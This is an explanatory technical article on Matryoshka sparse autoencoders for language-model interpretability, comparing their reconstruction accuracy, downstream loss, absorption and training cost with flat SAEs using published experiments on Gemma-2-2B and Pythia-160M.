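# Reconstruction cost and distorted early latents in Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

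## What does a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder train for, and how is its quality measured?

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations to break them into parts that a person can read. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the Matryoshka version, named after Russian nesting dolls, the first few dictionary entries must rebuild the activations as well as they can alone, as must the first several thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. This keeps general concepts such as "female name" whole, whereas an ordinary SAE tends to leave gaps in them.

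A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two drawbacks. The full dictionary reconstructs activations less accurately than an ordinary one that uses equally many entries per token, and the earliest entries take on parts of more specific concepts, even on text where those concepts are absent. These drawbacks matter in practice because the method is used on current open models. Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3, includes a Matryoshka loss. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) evaluates the suite on models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

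### The sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, its activations, for each token at each layer. SAEs are often trained on the residual stream, the running vector that successive layers read from and add to. The individual coordinates of this vector are seldom interpretable. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Each of these directions is called a *feature*. An SAE is an attempt to recover the features from the activations without labels.

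For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each dictionary entry has a *latent*, whose activation is one entry of $f(x)$. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), and the dot product of this direction with $x$ gives the latent's raw activation. The encoder bias shifts the threshold at which the latent fires, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets negative values, and usually weak positive ones, to zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation. The decoder bias is a constant, and the reconstruction equals it when no latent fires.

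Latent activations are never negative, so a latent can only add its decoder direction to the reconstruction. If it adds too much along some direction, only another latent with an opposing decoder component can cancel the excess. The encoder and decoder directions are separate parameters, so a latent can fire in response to one direction in the input and add a different one to the reconstruction.

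Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$, but this alone would not limit how many latents fire at once, and a sum of thousands of terms is no easier to interpret than the original vector. Early SAEs therefore added a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), which also shrinks every activation towards zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to the whole batch instead. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The average number of active latents per token, known as *L0*, is then $k$ during training, but individual tokens can use more or fewer. In one of their SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold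 replaces the ranking, so that a token's latents no longer depend on which other tokens share its batch. They estimate this threshold by taking the smallest positive activation in each of a number of batches and averaging them.

The training loss also includes an auxiliary term that keeps more of the dictionary in use. Many latents in a large dictionary stop firing early in training and never recover, because a latent that does not fire receives no gradient from the reconstruction. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died this way without countermeasures. Part of their remedy is the auxiliary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$, where $e = x-\hat{x}$ is the error left by the live latents and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of that error from dead latents only, usually the 512 with the largest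 activations. The term's coefficient $\alpha$ is small, typically 1/32. The term does not affect which features are general or specific.

### Absorption

Sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, and when one feature implies another, optimizing for sparsity can make latents harder to interpret. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words in general, including "she", "her", "girl", and names like "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was similar but no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. Someone who read the general latent's activations would conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

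This is *absorption*, in which a parent latent stops firing where a child latent fires because the child latent's decoder includes the parent's direction. The parent feature is general, and the child is a more specific feature that occurs only when the parent does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect and traced it to the sparsity objective. For example, if the parent is "starts with S" and the child is "short", a faithful dictionary needs both latents active on the word "short". But if the "short" latent's decoder already includes the "starts with S" direction, the parent latent need not fire, and the SAE gets the same reconstruction with one active latent.

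They found this pair in an SAE for the Gemma-2-2B language model. The main "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short". The latent for "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with the first-letter direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When they removed that component from the "short" latent, it no longer had a strong effect on which letter the model said the word begins with. The child latent therefore carried the missing first-letter information, and the model used it.

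Larger dictionaries make this worse, since they have more room for specialised latents. A small dictionary avoids much of it but has no latent for Lily. The usual advice was to train dictionaries of several sizes and look at each.

In December 2024 Noa Nabeshima and, independently, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed nesting smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, so that a single dictionary could have both general and specific latents. A general latent must also help rebuild the input in a smaller dictionary that has no "Lily" latent, so it cannot stop firing on "Lily" just because the larger dictionary has a latent for it.

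### The nested loss

Order the latents from first to last and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix sizes, the largest of which is the full dictionary. A *prefix* is the first $m$ latents. The Matryoshka loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \left( W_{\text{dec}}^{(1:m)} f_{1:m}(x) + b_{\text{dec}} \right) \right\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the expression in round brackets is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. With only one prefix, the full dictionary, this reduces to the loss of an ordinary or *flat* SAE.

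The main example is the SAE that Bussmann and colleagues presented at ICML 2025. It has 65,536 latents and five prefixes, and they trained it on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream with 500 million tokens. They made five versions, with L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

| Prefix size | Latents added by this prefix | Reconstruction losses that include the added latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
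| 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 |
| 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 |
| 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 |

In the standard version, the five squared errors have equal weight (every *loss weight* $\beta_m$ is 1). Later variants set a separate $\beta_m$ for each error. Even with equal weights, some latents receive gradients from more reconstructions than others, as the last column shows. The first 2,048 latents, called the *early latents*, receive gradients from all five reconstructions, four of which lack some or all of the more specific latents. More than half of the latents in the dictionary receive a gradient only from the last reconstruction.

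The five nested SAEs are one SAE whose reconstruction error is measured at five points. The encoder runs once over all 65,536 latents, and BatchTopK selects the active ones once. The code then starts from the decoder bias, adds the contribution of the first 2,048 latents and records the error, adds the next 4,096 and records it again, and so on. These extra steps lengthened training by about half.

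Because active latents are selected once from the whole dictionary, all prefixes share one sparsity budget. An L0 of 40 means that a token has 40 active latents on average across the dictionary, with no fixed number for each prefix. Latents are selected by the strength of their activations, and most of those selected are early ones. In a smaller Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, about 22 of the 32 active latents were among the first 2,304.

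In their TinyStories and toy experiments, Bussmann and colleagues drew new prefix lengths at random at each training step instead of fixing them. SAEs that rely on an L1 penalty apply it within every prefix. On Gemma-2-2B, fixed prefixes with BatchTopK did slightly better, and this is the version they compare with flat SAEs.

### A two-feature example

A numerical example makes it easier to see what the nested loss rewards. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses a model with only two features, small enough to work out by hand. The parent $f_1$ and the child $f_2$, which occurs only with the parent, are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation is $f_1$ alone on 30% of tokens, $f_1+f_2$ on 10%, and zero on the remaining 60%.

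Consider an SAE with two latents and zero biases. A faithful dictionary has one latent for $f_1$ and one for $f_2$. It reconstructs every token perfectly, with an L0 of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. Suppose instead that the first latent keeps the decoder direction $f_1$ but has the encoder direction $f_1 - f_2$, so its activation is exactly zero when both features are present. The second latent detects $f_2$ and has the decoder direction $f_1 + f_2$. Reconstruction is still perfect, but L0 falls to 0.4. This solution is an example of absorption, and sparsity pressure pushes a flat SAE toward it.

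Nesting gives the faithful dictionary a lower loss than the absorbing one if the first latent is also a prefix by itself. In the faithful dictionary, that latent reconstructs $f_1$ wherever it occurs and misses only $f_2$, an error of 1 on a tenth of the tokens, or 0.1 on average. In the absorbing dictionary, it is inactive on those tokens and misses $f_1+f_2$, which has squared length 2, so the average error is 0.2. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so the nested losses differ by 0.1. The faithful dictionary does not quite minimise the nested loss, because the first latent has a lower error still on its own if it leans slightly towards $f_2$, an effect known as hedging.

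### Measuring the reconstruction

Two numbers describe how much an SAE loses. *Variance explained* compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,x\|_2^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returns the average activation scores 0. Some papers instead report the fraction on the right, the normalised mean-squared error, for which lower is better. The total variance in the two-feature example is 0.33, so the faithful first latent explains about 70% of it by itself and the absorbing one about 39%.

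Variance explained treats equally large errors the same in every direction, whether or not the language model uses that direction. *Downstream loss* tests how well the SAE reconstructs the part of the activations that the model uses. The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the next-token cross-entropy loss rises above that of the unmodified model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers SAEs for the Qwen3 models, reports both measures, treating the change in loss as primary and variance explained as secondary.

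Many papers convert the downstream loss into a score called loss recovered. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, defines it as $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$, where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstructions in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Replacing activations with zeros damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues placed a 16-million-latent SAE inside GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but the resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Small differences near the top of this scale can therefore correspond to large differences in the model's behaviour.

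Neither measure means much without the L0. Reconstruction gets easier as an SAE is allowed to use more latents on each token, and it becomes trivial when the L0 is close to the dimension of the activations. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of dictionary size and L0. For 65,536 latents, it gives a normalised error of about 0.45 at an L0 of 32 and about 0.40 at 64. This doubling of L0 raises the variance explained by four or five points without changing the method or improving any latent. An SAE with a higher L0 than another may therefore reconstruct better for that reason alone.

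Two SAEs should therefore be compared at equal L0, a rule called *matched sparsity*. Their dictionaries should also be the same size, because a larger dictionary, like a higher L0, makes a low error easier to reach. BatchTopK makes L0 easy to match because the experimenter sets it directly. With SAEs that learn their own firing thresholds, the experimenter has to try a range of penalties and choose the SAE whose L0 is closest to the target. As a result, some published comparisons have used SAEs with clearly different sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs with each method at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many of their other measures also change with sparsity.

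Good reconstruction does not guarantee a useful dictionary, even at matched sparsity. An infinitely large dictionary could store a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but it would explain nothing about the model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as a necessary but not sufficient test.

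## How much reconstruction accuracy and downstream loss does nesting cost?

In the best-controlled comparison so far, nesting reduces variance explained by about two percentage points. Its effect on downstream loss is less clear. Below an L0 of about 100, Matryoshka SAEs do worse than the best flat SAEs. Above that, the difference is close to the smallest that the published measurements can detect.

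### Variance explained

The two-point figure comes from the Gemma-2-2B experiment described above. Bussmann and colleagues compared their five Matryoshka SAEs, with L0s from 20 to 320, against six flat architectures from the SAEBench suite: TopK, BatchTopK, the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, Gated and P-Annealing. JumpReLU SAEs learn a firing threshold for each latent. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. P-Annealing SAEs start with the L1 penalty and gradually make it closer to a count of active latents.

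The flat SAEs had dictionaries of the same size and were trained on the same tokens, in the same order and with the same hyperparameters. BatchTopK is the closest control because the Matryoshka SAEs use its activation function and differ from it only in the nested losses.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explains 70% of the variance in the activations and the BatchTopK SAE explains 72%. The BatchTopK SAE also explains more at the other sparsity levels. This consistency matters because Bussmann and colleagues trained only one Matryoshka SAE at each level, so the gap at any one level could be due to chance.

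The drop from 72% to 70% explained raises the unexplained share from 28% to 30%, a relative increase of about 7%. The published percentages are whole numbers, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 11%. The unexplained part often worries SAE users because the latents don't show what the model does with it.

If Gemma-2-2B followed the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, a Matryoshka SAE would need a third to a half more active latents to match BatchTopK, or roughly 53 to 60 per token instead of 40. This estimate is rough because the formula describes a different model.

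### Downstream loss

Nesting looks better when measured by downstream loss. Bussmann and colleagues found that at larger L0s, Gemma-2-2B's cross-entropy was about the same with Matryoshka SAEs as with flat ones, even though the Matryoshka SAEs still explained less variance. Their claim is weaker for sparser SAEs.

Below an L0 of 100, Karvonen and colleagues rank seven architectures by loss recovered, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500 the differences shrink, and all but P-Annealing and ReLU perform about equally well. The same fidelity trends appeared in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Larger dictionaries recovered more loss in every architecture, including Matryoshka.

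However, the two papers share researchers, training code and flat SAEs, so SAEBench is another analysis of largely the same experiment rather than an independent replication.

The low-L0 region is also where people mostly use SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across their metrics. For the Matryoshka SAEs of Gemma Scope 2, *Beyond a Bag of Features* lists three target L0 ranges of about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, the first two of which are entirely below 100.

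Bussmann and colleagues also found a gap in downstream loss in the shorter training runs they used to test their design choices. After 200 million tokens, the standard Matryoshka SAE had a higher cross-entropy than BatchTopK, while a version that gave less weight to the small prefixes nearly matched BatchTopK. They argue that the gap disappears with more training, higher L0s and larger dictionaries, and they kept equal weights for that reason.

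The same runs include Matryoshka SAEs with different numbers of prefixes:

| Number of prefixes | Smallest prefix, out of 65,536 latents | Loss recovered, compared with five prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,192 | higher |
| 5 | 2,048 | – |
| 10 | 384 | much lower |

Downstream accuracy therefore falls as nesting increases. The comparison does not separate the effect of the number of prefixes from the effect of the smallest prefix's size, because both change together. An SAE that had to reconstruct the input from only 384 latents might lose accuracy even if it had few other prefixes.

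### Measurements from 2026

These claims can be checked on a later set of SAEs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens of web text to find out how much data an SAE needs. Their SAEs include BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions with 16,384 and 65,536 latents and target L0s of 80 and 160. The Matryoshka versions divide the dictionary into the same five fractions that Bussmann and colleagues used. They also use the SAEBench training code, but the text and the training runs are new.

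The results after 500 million tokens are:

| Model and layer | Latents | L0, BatchTopK | L0, Matryoshka | Loss recovered, BatchTopK | Loss recovered, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 159.9 | 159.3 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 161.8 | 160.2 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
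| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 16,384 | 125.0 | 117.6 | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 16,384 | 204.5 | 194.1 | 0.970 | 0.966 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 65,536 | 267.7 | 279.1 | 0.961 | 0.958 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 65,536 | 362.0 | 379.4 | 0.970 | 0.966 |

The flat SAE recovers more of the loss in seven of the eight pairs and ties in the other. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the differences are barely measurable. Scores near the top of the scale take only a few values (0.984, 0.985, 0.987, 0.988, 0.990, 0.992), probably because the model ran in a 16-bit number format. A difference of 0.002 is therefore one step between adjacent values, and the largest difference, 0.003, is two steps.

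The Pythia-160M scores do not have this problem, but their sparsity matches less well because the L0s ended up well above their targets. With 16,384 latents, the nested SAEs used 5–6% fewer active latents than the flat ones, which may account for some of their deficit. With 65,536 latents, they used 4–5% more and still recovered less of the loss. Sparsity cannot explain that result, so the two pairs at this size are better evidence that nesting worsens downstream loss than anything in the Gemma results. The unrecovered share rises from 3.9% to 4.2% in one pair and from 3.0% to 3.4% in the other. These relative increases of about 8% and 13% are no smaller than the 7% rise in unexplained variance on Gemma-2-2B.

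Results at the smaller token budgets give little support to the idea that the gap closes with more training. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, the two architectures are level at 5 million tokens and 0.002 apart at 500 million. With 65,536 latents at the same L0, they are 0.005 apart at 5 million tokens, level at 50 million and 0.003 apart at 500 million. Differences this small between single runs do not establish a trend in either direction. Bussmann and colleagues may still be right that the gap closes in their own set-up, where the shorter runs used 200 million tokens.

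Two other recent papers provide weaker evidence. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Matryoshka SAEs as similar to TopK SAEs but slightly worse on attention and MLP components, which write to the residual stream. This agrees in direction with the Gemma results. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) covers SAEs for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, but its nested SAE has a smaller dictionary than the flat ones to save computation, so a difference in fidelity could come from size alone.

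### Are the latents "more meaningful"?

To explain why reconstruction is worse but downstream loss is similar, Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka SAEs may learn "more meaningful features" that better capture what the model represents. On this view, the nested SAE reconstructs the raw activations less accurately but keeps the parts that matter for the model's predictions.

A plainer explanation is that the extra error happens to lie mostly in directions that the language model barely uses. For a small reconstruction error $\delta = \hat{x}-x$, the change in the model's loss on a token is approximately

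$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The squared error is simply $\delta^\top\delta$. An error along such a direction adds to the squared error but hardly changes the loss.

Suppose that 5 of the flat SAE's 28 points of unexplained variance lie in directions the model relies on and the other 23 lie elsewhere. A nested SAE with 5 unexplained points in those directions and 25 elsewhere would explain two points less variance, but the model could predict text equally well from its reconstructions. This could happen whether or not the nested SAE's latents were easier to interpret.

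*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) reports a correlation of about 0.8 between reconstruction error and downstream loss across its SAEs. About a third of the variation in one measure (1 − 0.8² = 0.36) is not linearly related to the other, so the two often disagree, and a two-point gap in variance explained could easily fail to appear in the downstream loss.

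The two explanations are compatible. If an SAE's latents matched the features that the model uses, its errors would tend to fall in less important directions. But similar downstream loss is not enough to show that this has happened. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs also catch up with BatchTopK above an L0 of about 100, which is evidence against it because they have no nested losses. If more meaningful latents explain the convergence for Matryoshka SAEs, then the convergence for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs needs a different explanation.

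The runs with different numbers of prefixes are harder to reconcile with the idea that keeping general features whole makes the reconstruction more useful to the model. If it did, absorption and downstream loss should have improved together, but one improved as the other worsened. The three-prefix SAE recovered more of the loss than the five-prefix one but had more absorption. The ten-prefix SAE had slightly less absorption but recovered much less of the loss. These were shorter runs on one layer of one model, so they do not settle the question. A more direct test would compare how much of each SAE's error lies in directions that strongly affect the later layers.

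### Small prefixes against separately trained SAEs

The comparisons so far use the full dictionary. But a Matryoshka SAE also contains several smaller SAEs, which are prefixes of that dictionary, and someone who wants only general features might use one of those alone. Bussmann and colleagues tested how well the prefixes reconstruct by comparing each one with a separate BatchTopK SAE trained to match its size and sparsity. The Matryoshka SAE had 36,864 latents.

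| Latents in the prefix and in the matching flat SAE | L0 of both |
|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 29 |
| 36,864 | 32 |

The comparison needs matched L0s because the smallest prefix gets only part of the shared sparsity budget. A flat SAE with 2,304 latents and an L0 of 32 would have had an unfair advantage over that prefix.

The separately trained SAEs explained more variance than the prefixes. Nesting also raised downstream loss, most for the smallest prefixes and less as the prefixes grew. The smallest prefixes contain only the early latents, which hold the general features that are the main reason for using the method.

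A Matryoshka SAE saves its user from training separate SAEs of several sizes, but its small prefixes are less accurate than separate SAEs of the same size. The latents in the 2,304-latent prefix have to reconstruct the input together and also work as part of four larger dictionaries, while those in a separate SAE of that size only have to do the first.

### Progressive coding

Peter and Søgaard wanted a *progressive coder*, an SAE that still reconstructs well when the user keeps only its first $G$ latents, for any choice of $G$. Such an SAE would let people trade accuracy for computation without training a new dictionary each time. A Matryoshka SAE is an obvious candidate. They compared it with the much simpler method of training a flat SAE, sorting its latents by importance and cutting off the least important ones.

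The latents in a flat SAE can be sorted because their order is arbitrary. Swapping two latents, along with their encoder and decoder directions, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Peter and Søgaard tried two measures of importance, how often a latent fires and the average of its squared activation. The second gave the lower error at every cut-off.

Pruning can work because a small part of the dictionary accounts for most of the reconstruction. In flat TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, Peter and Søgaard found that both measures of importance roughly follow a power law over their middle range, with exponents between about −1.0 and −1.3. Importance falls even faster among the least important latents. They also fitted a formula that predicts a pruned SAE's error from its original size, its sparsity and the number of latents kept, with an $R^2$ of 0.978 on a logarithmic scale.

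Their Matryoshka SAEs had three prefixes, of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. The SAEs used TopK with 64, 128, 256 or 512 active latents and were trained on layer 2 residual stream activations from Gemma-2-2B over 50 million tokens. For each Matryoshka SAE, they also trained three flat SAEs, one for each prefix size. When they shortened a dictionary, they reduced the number of active latents in proportion.

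The nested SAEs reconstructed better than the pruned flat ones when both were cut to the same size. They also did better on downstream loss and on representational similarity, which measures how well the distances between reconstructed activations match those between the originals. Sorting the latents of the Matryoshka SAE improved its results further.

This is consistent with the two-point loss that Bussmann and colleagues found. The advantage over pruned SAEs applies to shortened dictionaries, and a flat SAE isn't trained to work well after most of its latents are removed. For the full dictionary, Peter and Søgaard say only that their Matryoshka SAEs "closely track" flat SAEs of the same size.

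The gap at full size may have been smaller in their experiment because the nesting was milder. Their smallest prefix held a quarter of the dictionary, compared with one thirty-second in the main Gemma-2-2B experiment, and they used three prefixes instead of five. Their L0s were also mostly higher. Each prefix selected its own largest activations, so the small prefixes did not have to share a sparsity budget with the rest of the dictionary. The layer and the amount of training also differed, and it is unclear from this experiment which of these differences mattered.

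One of Peter and Søgaard's results seems to conflict with the matched test of small prefixes. The first 16,384 latents of a 65,536-latent Matryoshka SAE did better than a flat SAE trained with 16,384 latents from the start. But a flat SAE sorted and pruned from 65,536 latents also did better than the small one, so nesting cannot be the whole explanation. Both 65,536-latent SAEs, once cut down, did worse than a sorted flat SAE that had started with 32,768 latents. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. A severe cut then keeps some of these narrower latents and discards others.

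Peter and Søgaard also tried drawing a new prefix length at random at each training step, uniformly between one latent and the full dictionary, and this improved their results. Bussmann and colleagues saw no such gain, possibly because the two groups measured different things. Random lengths train an SAE to work when cut at any point, which Peter and Søgaard tested, whereas Bussmann and colleagues evaluated the full dictionary.

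The flat SAEs did better on interpretability. Peter and Søgaard asked the language model Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation of each latent from examples and then to predict the latent's activations on new text. The predictions matched the true activations less well for the Matryoshka SAE than for the flat TopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE was about level with SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's earlier suite for Gemma 2, and clearly better than an SAE with random weights. It also scored slightly lower than the flat TopK SAE in another test, where the language model judged whether highlighted tokens activated a latent.

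The lower scores come mainly from the later latents. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.74 in the smallest prefix of the Matryoshka SAE and 0.57 in the outermost one. The judging test showed a similar pattern, where scores were good for the earliest latents and dropped quickly after them.

Peter and Søgaard conclude that pruned flat SAEs reconstruct less well than nested ones but are more interpretable. Their evidence for interpretability is indirect, because they did not score the pruned SAEs separately. They reasoned that reordering leaves each latent unchanged. This is true, but pruning keeps only the latents with the largest activations, which may be easier or harder to explain than average. A fairer test would compare these latents with those in a Matryoshka prefix of the same size, where the nested SAE has its best scores.

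### Training time

Nesting also slows training. The five prefixes in the main experiment added about 50% to training time, while Peter and Søgaard report that each training step took about 1.25 times as long with three prefixes. The ratio falls quickly in sparser and larger SAEs.

These figures depend heavily on how the code decodes the prefixes. Peter and Søgaard used a sparse kernel, a routine that multiplies only the decoder directions of active latents. With very few active latents, encoding takes about six times as much work as decoding, so some extra decoding adds little to the total. Their kernel still decodes every prefix from the beginning, repeating work already done for smaller prefixes. They expect a version without this repetition could be noticeably faster.

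Bussmann and colleagues avoid this repetition by keeping a running total, which takes the same number of decoding multiplications as one ordinary decoding pass. Much of the additional 50% therefore probably comes from handling five intermediate reconstructions and their errors, and better engineering might reduce it.

The value of the extra training time depends on what the user would otherwise train. Five separate SAEs of the sizes in the main experiment would have 118,784 latents in total, about 1.8 times as many as the largest alone. If training time is proportional to dictionary size, training all five would take about 1.8 times as long as training the largest, compared with 1.5 times for the Matryoshka SAE. For the three sizes that Peter and Søgaard used, the figures are 1.75 and 1.25. Someone who needs only one large dictionary would not save time by training a Matryoshka SAE.

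Because the Matryoshka SAE takes longer to train, comparisons on equal numbers of tokens also give it more computation. A flat SAE could process about 750 million tokens in the time the Matryoshka SAE takes to process 500 million. Training the flat SAE on those extra tokens would probably change the measured gap very little, since even a tenfold increase in data has had only a small effect. When Ghosh and colleagues raised the training data for their 65,536-latent BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from 50 million to 500 million tokens, loss recovered rose from 0.987 to 0.990 at an L0 of 80 and stayed at 0.992 at an L0 of 160.

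## Why does nesting raise the reconstruction error?

A Matryoshka SAE explains less variance than a flat one because it is trained to reduce the errors of the smaller prefixes as well as the error of the full dictionary, and changes that reduce the prefixes' errors can increase the full dictionary's error.

### The constrained optimum

Let $E(\theta)$ be the average squared error of the full dictionary with parameters $\theta$, and let $R(\theta)$ be the sum of the errors of the smaller prefixes. Both SAEs have the same dictionary size and the same L0, so they choose from the same set of parameters. Leaving aside the small auxiliary term, the flat SAE minimises $E$ and the Matryoshka SAE minimises $E + R$. If $\theta_F$ and $\theta_N$ are the flat and nested global minima, then

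$$E(\theta_F) \;\le\; E(\theta_N) \;\le\; E(\theta_F) + \big[R(\theta_F) - R(\theta_N)\big].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $\theta_F$ is defined as the parameters that minimize $E$, so adding an objective cannot lower $E$ further. The right-hand inequality holds because $\theta_N$ has the lowest sum. The full dictionary therefore loses at most as much accuracy from nesting as the prefixes gain.

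This argument does not determine the size of the gap. The gap is zero if some set of parameters minimises both losses, but it could be large, because a flat SAE is not trained to reconstruct the input from only part of its dictionary. The argument also does not apply to downstream loss, which neither SAE is trained to minimise.

Training also does not always reach the global minimum. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified loss in which features occur one at a time. They prove that it has many *partial minima*, points where small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the error. Their smallest example has two orthogonal features and two latents. One latent fires on both features and adds their average, while the other is dead. This leaves half of the total squared norm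 unexplained, although two latents could reconstruct both features perfectly.

In practice, too, SAE training can stop short of the best solution. When Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead latents after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss. A Matryoshka SAE could therefore reconstruct activations better than a flat one if its extra losses steered training away from bad minima. But nested training sometimes gets stuck too. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Nabeshima (2024) found that most runs on toy data recovered the true features, but some left one or two latents in a bad state. On Gemma-2-2B, the flat SAE explained more variance at every sparsity level, so any help nesting gave in avoiding bad minima was too small to put the Matryoshka SAE ahead.

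Tang and colleagues also describe absorption as a partial minimum that training falls into because features form hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption than flat SAEs, but their reconstruction error is higher. If absorption were only a failure of training, preventing it should lower the error. The higher error fits better with absorption being a good solution to the flat SAE's training objective, even though it makes the latents harder to interpret.

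### Absorption saves active latents

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), which introduced one version of the method, attributes the higher reconstruction error to the loss of absorption. Absorption lets an SAE describe a token with fewer active latents, so an SAE that cannot absorb needs more of them to describe the same token.

In the two-feature example, the parent occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with its child on 10%. A flat SAE with latents along $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$ has no error at an L0 of 0.4, whereas separate latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$ need an L0 of 0.5 to do the same.

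If both dictionaries are held to an L0 of 0.4, the one with separate latents has to lose one firing on a tenth of all tokens. If the child latent never fires, the reconstruction lacks $f_2$ on those tokens, and the average squared error is 0.1. This is 20% of the average squared norm, $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$, and 30% of the variance.

Whether nested training would result in this error depends on the sum of the two losses. The table gives both losses for a Matryoshka SAE whose smaller prefix contains only the first latent, with an L0 of 0.4 and zero biases.

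| Solution | Error of the full dictionary | Error of the first latent alone | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing: latents along $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First latent along $f_1$, child latent never fires | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| First latent tilted towards $f_2$, child latent never fires | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A flat SAE would learn the absorbing solution, which leaves no reconstruction error. The nested loss is the same for that solution and the untilted parent, and it is lowest when the first latent tilts towards the child, an effect known as hedging. The best nested solution therefore leaves an error of 0.07, about 14% of the squared norm. At an L0 of 0.5, the faithful dictionary also reconstructs every token perfectly and absorption no longer gives the flat SAE an advantage, so the error added by preventing absorption depends on how few latents can be active.

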